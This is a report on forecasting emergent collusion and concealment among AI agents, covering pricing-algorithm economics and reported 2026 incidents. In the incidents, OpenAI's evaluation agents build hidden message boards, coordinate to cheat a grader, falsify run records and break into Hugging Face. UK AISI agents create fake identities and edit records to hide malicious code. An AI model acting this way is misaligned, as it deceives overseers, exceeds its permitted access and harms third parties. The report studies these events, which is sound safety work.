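# Forecasting which multi-agent AI deployments will first show emergent collusion or concealment

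## What counts as emergent collusion or concealment?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on its surroundings through tools, messages or prices. Examples include a program that resets hotel room rates every hour and a system built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Businesses now run many agents at once, and these agents increasingly sell in the same marketplace, edit the same files or check each other's work. Economists have worried for about a decade that pricing agents might keep prices high together without any agreement between humans. AI safety researchers similarly worry that agents might work together against the people who run them and hide it.

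The two fields use several of the same words differently, so forecasting which real uses of agents will be the first to show such behaviour requires some care with terms.

### Agents and channels

Definitions of an agent vary. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) compares the features they mention most often. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues count a system built on a language model as an agent only if it plans, acts, observes the result and repeats.

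Simpler agents matter too, because most experiments on collusion used them. These agents usually use Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit for each price in each situation. The program tries prices at random at first and later picks the one with the highest estimate. It can only set prices, whereas a language-model agent can also write to a competitor.

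A channel is any means by which one agent can pass information to another, whether or not anyone built it for that purpose. Reid and colleagues count as channels requests between programs, plain messages, and files that two agents both read and write. A posted price is also a channel, because every competitor can see it.

### When cooperation becomes collusion

Most cooperation between agents is welcome. A coding agent that splits a job among several helpers needs them to share what they find, and two self-driving cars on the same road should coordinate.

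Collusion is coordination between agents that should act independently or compete, at the expense of customers, operators or the public. The test is who loses from the coordination and whether anyone was relying on the agents to act separately. If the pricing agents of two petrol stations both hold their prices up, they are colluding, because drivers pay more and were counting on the stations to compete. Collusion can also happen outside a market. If one agent writes code and a second agent, assigned to check it, approves all of it so that both can finish, they are colluding because the operator loses the independent check it was relying on. But two agents that work for the same buyer and compare notes before negotiating with a seller are not colluding. The seller may lose money, but nobody expected the agents to act separately.

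Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe collusion in the ordinary sense as secretive cooperation at the expense of others, and add that AI systems with complementary interests can collude, just as rivals can. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) emphasizes secret collaboration that gets around the rules or aims of a system's designer, which fits the code review better than the petrol stations. Both definitions include secrecy, but colluding sellers may display their prices publicly, so it is better to treat concealment separately from collusion.

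Harmful collusion can be hard to distinguish from beneficial cooperation. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion in simulated markets, calls this the "boundary problem" and lists it among the field's open challenges. For example, agents of rival sellers do some good when they warn each other about a fraudulent buyer, but they could use the same channel to share next week's prices. The agents' independence is often easier to establish than whether their coordination is harmful. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson relies on independence to classify as collusion the incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

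Collusion is explicit when agents exchange messages that propose or confirm a common plan. For example, one seller's agent suggests that both stay at 10 dollars, and the other agrees. Collusion is tacit when agents exchange no such messages and each responds only to what the others visibly do, as when an agent learns that every price cut brings a matching cut the next day and stops cutting. Hammond and colleagues expect this distinction to break down for some agents, whose communication can look very unlike human speech. For example, a pattern in the last digits of a price could serve as a message. They also point out that decisions can match because of a common cause. Two copies of one model may settle on the same high price because they are identical. If neither reacts to the other, this is not tacit collusion, even though customers pay just as much.

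### Emergent behaviour and concealment

Behaviour is emergent if no developer, operator or user instructed or intended it. For example, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told language-model agents in lay terms to maximise long-term profit. The instructions did not suggest collusion or retaliation, or mention that the competitor was a computer, and the agents could communicate only through prices. Prices still rose above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the instructions repeated the focus on long-term profit than when the instructions mentioned selling more by charging less. Neither version asked for collusion, so the result counts as emergent under both.

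The espionage campaign run by the hacking group GTG-1002 does not count, because people designed it, even though many agents took part and the way the work was divided hid its purpose. According to Anderson, the group split the campaign into harmless-looking pieces and had separate copies of Anthropic's model Claude carry them out, which got the work past the company's safeguards.

Reid and colleagues use "emergent" in another sense, to mean behaviour that arises from interaction and that no single agent shows alone. Collusion tends to fit both senses because it takes at least two agents, but concealment may not, because one agent can do it alone.

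Concealment is conduct that keeps operators, monitors or graders from seeing what agents did or agreed to do. For example, an agent might delete the record of a forbidden command, or two agents might exchange messages in file names that no monitor checks. Collusion and concealment can occur separately, since agents can collude openly and a single agent can hide a failed test.

Agents can be described as colluding or concealing without taking a view on whether they have minds. Reid and colleagues use "planning" and "colluding" to describe a pattern of agents' behaviour and its effects. Hammond and colleagues find it hard to attribute an intent to collude to basic trading algorithms. A definition that required intent would exclude such algorithms, whatever their effect on prices.

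### Measuring how far prices have risen

To judge whether a price is too high, economists compare it with the competitive benchmark. This is the price or profit to expect if each seller does the best it can for itself in a single round. They call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no seller can gain by changing only its own price. The benchmark price can be well above cost. Later studies adopted the simulated market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) as their standard test. In that market, two sellers at the benchmark charge about 47 per cent more than their costs, because their products differ and neither would win every customer by charging less.

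The monopoly price is the price that maximizes the sellers' combined profit, as if one owner set all the prices. It has a ceiling because customers can leave without buying, as *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) explains for the same market.

The profit gain share places an observed profit between these two points:

profit gain share = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

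If competitive profit is 20, monopoly profit is 30 and the sellers earn 27, their share of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would bring is (27 − 20) ÷ (30 − 20) = 0.7, or 70 per cent. When Calvano and colleagues let two Q-learning programs set prices against each other, the average share was between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how the programs learned.

The profit gain share drops below 0 when profits fall short of the benchmark, and a small positive value may mean nothing. The programs of Calvano and colleagues could choose from only 15 prices, and rounding the benchmark up to the next available price would by itself have produced a share of about 0.12. Some studies apply the formula to prices instead of profits, which can give a different value for the same outcome. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with a benchmark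 price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. They report an average of 0.67 on the price version, which means a price of about 1.78. If both sellers charge that price, this market's demand formula gives a profit gain share of about 0.87. The profit figure is higher because profit rises steeply just above the benchmark and flattens out near the monopoly price.

The researcher in a simulation knows demand and costs and can calculate both benchmarks, but an investigator in a real market has to estimate the benchmarks, and any error in those estimates affects the share.

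### Why a high price does not prove collusion

Economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices supported by a scheme of reward and punishment. Under such a scheme, a seller who undercuts the common price meets retaliation that makes the cut unprofitable. Prices can also be high because costs or demand rose, or because the sellers' software sets them poorly. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which learning algorithms held back output, and so raised prices, even more when they had no memory and no regard for the future. An algorithm without memory cannot punish a rival, so it is doubtful that those prices reflected collusion. Software that leaves competitors out of its demand estimates can also overprice, because it underestimates how readily customers will go elsewhere. Calvano and colleagues borrow the term "collusion by mistake" for such cases.

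Learning algorithms are well established to reach high prices, but whether they meet that standard is in dispute. Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price in response, and both prices then climbed back, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern in 1,024 pairs of programs, but when they forced a price up instead, the rival responded with the same kind of price cut. They also calculated that the most profitable departure from the common price raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average, so the supposed punishment did not deter it. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more modern learning method and found somewhat better support for interpreting the price cuts as punishment. In 36 per cent of simulations, learned punishments made a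 one-period departure unprofitable. In the rest, the gain from departing was typically a few hundredths of a per cent.

Some researchers avoid the problem by defining collusion broadly. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) distinguishes high algorithmic prices from collusion, but then uses "algorithmic collusion" for any price above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also use a broad definition, taken from Abada and co-authors, who think a precise one is premature. Such definitions are reasonable for laboratory work on harm to consumers, but they are too loose for a forecast because they would count overcharging by a badly tuned program as collusion. A high price is a reason to look further, but calling it collusion requires some sign that the agents' conduct depends on one another's, such as a consistent reaction to price cuts or a message.

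### Three kinds of deployment

Who owns the agents largely settles who can suffer from collusion and who is in a position to notice it.

AI laboratories run many of their own agents for research, training and testing, often as copies of one model. Collusion among these agents works against the developer, for instance when copies share answers to a test that each should have solved alone. The developer can record everything the agents do, but someone still has to read the record to find the collusion.

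Reid and colleagues, who consulted industry representatives, found that in mid-2026 other firms running agents in their own business rarely set out to make them coordinate. Coding tools do start helper agents for parts of a job, and different employees' assistants may encounter each other in shared documents, calendars or code. Customer-facing systems mostly pass a case from one agent to the next, often with only one active at a time. This creates fewer opportunities for collusion than the phrase "multi-agent system" suggests. If collusion does occur, it will probably harm the firm itself or its customers.

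In open settings, agents with different owners interact, such as the pricing agents of competing shops, or a shopper's assistant and a seller's. Collusion in these settings includes price-fixing between rivals. Each owner sees only its own agent's records, and the customers who pay higher prices because of collusion see none.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by who governs them, so their categories differ from the ones used here. They put laboratories and other firms together under "singular governance", where one organisation controls every agent. A marketplace with common rules is "federated", and only the public internet, with no central authority, is "open". A forecast should treat laboratories as a separate category because their agents include models still in training or under test.

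### What "first" means

Collusion can come to light long after it happens, and a court or regulator may or may not later make a finding. According to Anderson, OpenAI wiped its agents' original message board without detecting it, and the agents later set up another, which the company found. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, but the study that Hammond and colleagues cite as linking the algorithms to higher margins dates from 2020. Business at OECD, a business lobby, observed in 2023 that the number of algorithmic collusion cases had not grown significantly since 2017, and asked whether competition agencies were really missing anything. The lack of growth could equally mean that collusion is rare or that it goes undetected.

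Which case is discovered first depends partly on what records are kept and how soon someone examines them. A laboratory that reads its logs may report an incident within weeks, while tacit collusion between shops could continue for years before an economist collects the price data.

Proving collusion to an authority is a separate hurdle. According to Wolters Kluwer's *OECD Workshop Addresses Algorithms and Collusion Issues*, a finding of illegal agreement traditionally requires some proof of direct or indirect contact between the firms, and tacit collusion normally falls outside antitrust law. Pricing agents could therefore collude tacitly, and a published study could document it, without any ruling against them. Cases can also end without a ruling. The US dispute over RealPage, whose software allegedly helped competing landlords align rents, ended in a settlement with commitments about future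 conduct, according to the law firm Bristows.

People would disagree about how to settle the question "Will AI agents collude by the end of 2027?" A usable version has to specify the setting, the evidence required and the deadline, and make clear that the agents were not instructed to collude. One example is "Will a court, a competition authority or a published study report by 31 December 2027 that language-model agents of at least two owners, selling in a live marketplace, kept prices above the competitive benchmark by responding to one another, without being instructed to?"

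This wording excludes simulations and laboratory fleets. Whoever reports the case must have read the agents' instructions, since otherwise nobody could rule out that a human asked for high prices. There must also be evidence that the agents responded to each other, not just that prices were high. The deadline applies to the report, not to the conduct, so the question would still resolve as "no" if collusion started in 2026 but was first reported in 2028.

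## Has it already happened?

AI agents have already colluded in an AI laboratory. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents that were each supposed to take a cybersecurity test alone found one another through a shared software store. Without being told to, they worked together on ways to cheat the test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers May to July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is by outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them access to the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning, and they concentrated on 7 to 13 July.

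### A message board, wiped and rebuilt

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent's code can reach. Many had no internet access, but agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. The agents all used the same store and shared credentials for it.

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. While trying to reach them through Artifactory, it happened to leave a file there. Four days later another agent, which needed a missing protein database, left a file on purpose: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes on 13 May and added their own. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI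 saw an agent using this makeshift message board.

A month later, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, 27 June, and responders traced it to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. On-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports prominently.

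On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents brought Artifactory down. OpenAI discovered the intrusion and on 6 July switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the board. Anderson's statement that OpenAI wiped the board without detecting it needs qualifying, because employees had seen the board at least twice. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know it existed or why it mattered.

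Evaluations resumed on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents, and by the next day the agents were communicating again. One agent, stuck on an impossible task, found that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could read the folders' names. It created a folder named with a request for help. This started the main message board, where 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours. Wijk and colleagues found that other agents had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier, which the agent that started the main board did not know about.

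About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board existed. Erasing the messages did not undo whatever the model had learned from that period.

### Shared projects to cheat a grader

An ExploitGym task asks the agent to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. In an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, that vulnerability can't be used to break in. Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything.

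The agents did not simply submit the flags they had calculated, because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. The enormous effort that followed did not raise the agents' scores.

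From the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face, most activity on the board went into three projects. Agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter the records of their runs, and interfere with the grading. One long-running agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

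The agents also invented rules for working together. They named an "owner" for a shared resource, posted "hold" and "veto" messages, and set up personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. In many cases agents followed these rules, but the rules sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead.

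Agents did succeed in falsifying some records. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts. Every case they found was a small test and easy to spot, and they saw no agent succeed in erasing evidence of earlier cheating. However, OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the first finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts that contained the altered outputs. Perhaps the graders and monitors read a different record, but neither report confirms this.

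### The attacks on Hugging Face and on OpenAI itself

Agents attacked Hugging Face as part of their effort to understand the grader, because data from earlier test runs stored there might show how it worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to extract internal data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. By that afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They later reached dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

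The attack slowed at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including its main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected.

Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a cluster of research computers. The same day, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator rights there. A security alert that day led OpenAI to stop the evaluations, and on 20 July it linked the Hugging Face breach to its agents.

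### What the figures count

Wijk and colleagues measured their main figures on different groups of agents and records.

| Figure | What it was measured on |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents | ExploitGym agents that took part in the main message board from 8 to 13 July |
| Over 70,000 messages and files | A copy of about 1.2 million entries from that board, most of them fragments of files |
| About 700 attackers | Agents on the board that took part in the attack on Hugging Face |
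| Over 90 per cent joining | The 533 agents active on the board as the attack took off |
| About 7 per cent altered in places | At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, all selected for use of the board or signs of intrusion |

None of these figures is a rate for agents in general. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that week, so the 1,200 on the board were a small minority. Agents usually found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so it is less surprising that over 90 per cent of those active joined the attack. Even so, very few turned back once they saw what the others were doing.

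### How the agents reasoned about each other and about people

Agents often referred to "peers" and "the collective" in their chain of thought, the text in which models like these write out their reasoning as they work. Many did work that could not help with their own task, and some even ran experiments likely to make their own run fail. One agent agreed to such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds". The first agent appears to have gone ahead.

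Many of these volunteers had little working time left or believed they were already disqualified, so they were giving up less than the talk of sacrifice suggests. An agent with more at stake was more careful. It had first proposed that agents leave a program running after they submitted, to report back on the grader, but it deleted its own program minutes before submitting because it judged that the risk to its score outweighed the benefit to the others.

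The agents usually recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post accompanying the technical report, describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation.

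A few agents refused to join the attack, and OpenAI quotes some that called it unethical. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied.

Agents almost never considered telling a human what was going on. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that did, and found between three and six, none of which reported it. Some reasoned that this was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and others raised their concerns on the message board instead. The search relied on an AI classifier and could have missed cases, but even if it missed nine out of ten, fewer than one agent in twenty would have considered telling a human.

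The agents mostly tried to hide their actions from machines. They tried to fool the automated grader and often reasoned about getting past automated security checks. Wijk and colleagues found little reasoning about hiding from people. In the clearest examples, agents attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious code on Hugging Face. Misleading a grader still counts as concealment, and a human who later relied on an altered record would be misled too.

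### Why it happened

Impossible tasks were probably the main trigger. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the experts who built ExploitGym had suspected that some tasks could not be solved. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

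OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to participate on the message board. Their persistence may have led them to it, but agents that run longer also have more time to find it by chance.

The agents' readiness to work together probably also came from training. OpenAI trains its models to divide a job among subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. It found rare cases in training where agents without this tool improvised their own channel, and training then reinforced the habit. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. A researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that an agent trained to take assignments from other agents may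 also treat a stranger's message as an instruction, but they did not have the scope to test this.

None of this would have mattered much if the agents had been unable to leave messages for one another. They could do so in Artifactory, which lets one user see traces of another's activity, with only the permissions for installing software. Many businesses have similar places where agents can leave text, such as shared documents and code repositories.

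Finally, nobody was watching closely enough. OpenAI had automated monitors that read the chain of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That may be true, but an alert helps only if someone has the authority to stop the agents and understands why they should, and staff had already seen the board in May and June and let the work continue.

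No experiment has removed these causes one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. The closest thing to a test is an evaluation OpenAI built after the incident. In preliminary results, giving the models the instructions and software setup used in its public products made them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI has not reported whether the same setup also stops agents from leaving each other messages.

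### A second case at a government institute

A smaller case occurred the same month at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

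The institute was assessing the agents independently, but some coordinated across runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. These agents coordinated much less than those at OpenAI, where hundreds of agents divided up work and argued over plans. But in both cases agents built on what earlier agents had left behind, so agents can work together even if they never run at the same time.

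The Mythos 5 case also involved deceiving people. In the most serious run, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

It is unclear whether the agent understood that these people were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A mistaken belief that the test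 was closed therefore does not fully explain the attack, though these experiments did not examine the coordination.

The causes resemble those at OpenAI. Some prompts misled the agent into believing that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but it also broke the rules in some runs where it had everything it needed. The institute had no dedicated live monitoring of the evaluation, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes. General security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

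### How far the accounts can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and revised their report substantially after each return visit. OpenAI set the dates they could cover. The message boards in training, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's handling of the incident were out of scope, so OpenAI's own account is the only source on these. They could not run the research model themselves. They also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, and both questions matter a great deal for a forecast.

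Wijk and colleagues also had to leave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers saw no sign of lying but doubt they would have noticed it. The simplest counts are the most reliable. Wijk and colleagues traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their writers and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. The transcripts record a little over 90 per cent of the board's activity, because many have gaps or end early. Findings about motives are weaker, including that agents seldom tried to deceive people.

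The inquiry's independence is open to question. OpenAI supplied the data and about $400,000 of free computing credits, could remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. This is a reason to make such investigations compulsory, but not a strong reason to reject the findings, many of which embarrass OpenAI and one of which appears to contradict the company's own report.

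OpenAI's report has a different weakness. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that it quotes almost no reasoning from the models or from OpenAI's employees, so outsiders cannot judge for themselves why staff who saw the board let the work continue.

### Was it an outlier?

In its technical report, OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. This description has some merit, because the agents ran in enormous numbers, some for days, and without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. Anthropic traced four other incidents, in which its models reached real systems, to cybersecurity evaluations that also lacked the usual cyber safeguards.

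But the chronology supports the opposite reading. Agents built the first board in May while training on ordinary tasks, including ones that involved a spreadsheet and a protein database. After OpenAI erased it, agents set up two more within about a day of the restart, and those who built one of them didn't know about the other. UK AISI then saw a weaker form of the same behaviour, mostly in another company's model. The attack on Hugging Face may well have needed a rare combination of circumstances, but the communication that made it possible arose repeatedly and under fairly common conditions. OpenAI itself says it is hard to make sure that every task in a large training run can be solved as intended. In a blog post published the same day as the technical report, it calls the incident a "warning shot", which fits the evidence better.

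### What is left to forecast

In a laboratory where a single company owned all the agents, language-model agents have already coordinated against their operator without being told to, and have altered records to hide cheating. The collusion was explicit, since the agents proposed and agreed on plans in writing, and it kept OpenAI's evaluation from producing the independent results it was meant to.

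Neither case shows what agents do in ordinary business use, with production safeguards in place and tasks that can usually be completed. There was also no market in either case, since no agent was selling anything and no two agents worked for rival owners.

Cooperation was also unusually easy for the agents at OpenAI. They were all trying to get past the same grader, and one agent's pass did not disadvantage another, so sharing a discovery had almost no downside. By contrast, if two shops keep their prices high, either can win customers from the other by charging slightly less, and that incentive remains however friendly their agents' messages are.

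## When does it pay to coordinate without an agreement?

Tacit collusion lasts only if something keeps sellers from undercutting one another. Economists usually explain this restraint by the fact that the sellers will compete again, so one that undercuts today can expect a price war.

### When undercutting does not pay

Suppose two sellers each earn 50 a week while both keep their prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns 90 for one week before the other notices. From then on, both charge competitive prices and earn 20 a week each.

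Whether cheating pays depends on how much a seller values future profit. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight it puts on next week's profit relative to this week's. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 10 next week is worth 9 today. Because 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − δ), the two options are worth:

- keeping the price high: 50 ÷ (1 − δ)
- undercutting: 90 + 20δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Keeping the price high is at least as good if 50 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 90 + 20δ ÷ (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 50 ≥ 90 − 70δ, so δ must be at least 40 ÷ 70, or about 0.57. In general:

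δ ≥ (cheating profit − collusive profit) ÷ (cheating profit − competitive profit)

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 500 and cheating is worth 270. If δ falls to 0.5, cheating is worth more, at 110 compared with 100 for keeping the price high.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, applies this reasoning to sellers of identical goods with identical costs. A price war reduces everyone's profit to zero, and a seller that undercuts the others by a cent takes the whole market. If *n* sellers share the profit equally until one undercuts, the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*. It rises from 0.5 with two sellers to 0.67 with three and 0.8 with five, because each seller has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by undercutting.

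Sellers that change prices often meet these thresholds easily. At a yearly interest rate of 5 per cent, the daily discount factor is about 0.9999, which in principle would let more than 7,000 sellers sustain a monopoly price. This does not happen in practice. The condition shows only that a high price could last, and Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory gives little guidance on whether an industry will reach one. The sellers still have to settle on a price without talking and notice when someone undercuts it.

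### Which markets make it easier

Ivaldi and colleagues change one feature of the two-seller market at a time. Their formulas give these thresholds:

| Change to a market with two equal sellers | Lowest δ at which high prices can last |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 |
| Five sellers instead of two | 0.80 |
| The smaller seller has only 30 per cent of sales | 0.70 |
| Sellers can change prices only every fourth period | 0.84 |
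| Demand is randomly 50 per cent above or below average | 0.60 |
| A newcomer sells at cost in half of all periods | 0.67 |
| Demand grows by 10 per cent each period | 0.45 |

Frequent price changes help collusion because a cheater has less time to profit before the others respond. To discourage collusion, the US government has bought vaccines in bulk, so that suppliers bid rarely and each contract is large enough to be worth cheating for. Unstable demand hinders collusion because cheating is most tempting when sales are unusually high. Similar costs help because sellers with different costs must also settle how to divide the profit.

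Collusion is also easier when sellers can see each other's prices. Clarke (1983) recounts Stigler's 1964 point that when information is imperfect, what looks like cheating may just be an unusual result. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models how a cartel could police itself anyway.

Ivaldi and colleagues model a simple market in which two sellers see only their own sales, and demand disappears in some weeks. A seller that sells nothing cannot tell whether there were no customers or its rival undercut it. If it always assumed bad luck, the rival could cheat freely. So the sellers start a price war after any week without sales, and return to the high price after a fixed time. If demand disappears one week in five and the discount factor δ is 0.9, a two-week price war is just long enough to deter cheating. These wars cost the sellers about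 a quarter of the profit they would otherwise make. If demand disappears more than half the time, no price war is long enough. A price war can therefore be part of successful collusion, even if nobody cheated.

Sellers in online marketplaces have much less of this problem. Calvano and colleagues note that Amazon lets sellers look up the current and past prices of any product automatically.

### How a learning program gets there

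Calvano and colleagues tested whether Q-learning programs could arrive at collusion by trial and error. Each program's "situation" was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices each, there were 225 situations, and the program's table needed 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period the program updated one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

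The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ was 0.95. With an old estimate of 5.00, a profit of 0.30 and a best estimate of 5.20 in the new situation, the new estimate would be 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04.

A program that uses such a table can learn to retaliate without being programmed to. Because the situation includes the rival's last price, the program can learn to charge less after the rival has cut its price than after the rival has kept it high. If low profits regularly follow the program's own cuts, its estimated value of cutting falls.

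By the millionth period, the programs were choosing prices at random only about 2 per cent of the time. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and nearly all the sessions lasted until neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods.

The average profit gain share in the main experiment was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. Halving one seller's costs reduced the two-seller figure to 76 per cent, and adding a rival that entered and left at random reduced it to below 60 per cent. Theory predicts the direction of all these changes.

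The programs also priced almost competitively when punishment could not work. Their profit gains were small when they had no memory of past prices. Sustaining a monopoly price in this market requires a δ of about 0.4, and with a δ of 0.35 the share was only 16 per cent.

The forced price cuts gave more direct evidence. When both programs had settled on a price of 1.78 and one was forced to cut, the other lowered its price by about 13 per cent, to 1.54, regardless of the size of the first cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods, and the program forced to cut lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit on average. After a small cut, both prices fell further before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that prices would not overshoot like this if they were simply drifting back to a stable level.

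In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) found that Q-learning programs that take turns setting prices can also learn to collude if they have few prices to choose from. As the number of prices grew, they more often ended up in price cycles that were still above the competitive level.

### Are the programs too slow and too similar?

Learning took 850,000 periods on average at a typical setting. Hettich (2021) calculates in *Algorithmic Collusion* that this would take more than three years even at 30 price changes an hour, the most Amazon's interface allowed. At one change an hour, roughly the pace of German petrol stations, it would take 97 years. The delay matters much less in financial trading, where millions of interactions can happen within days.

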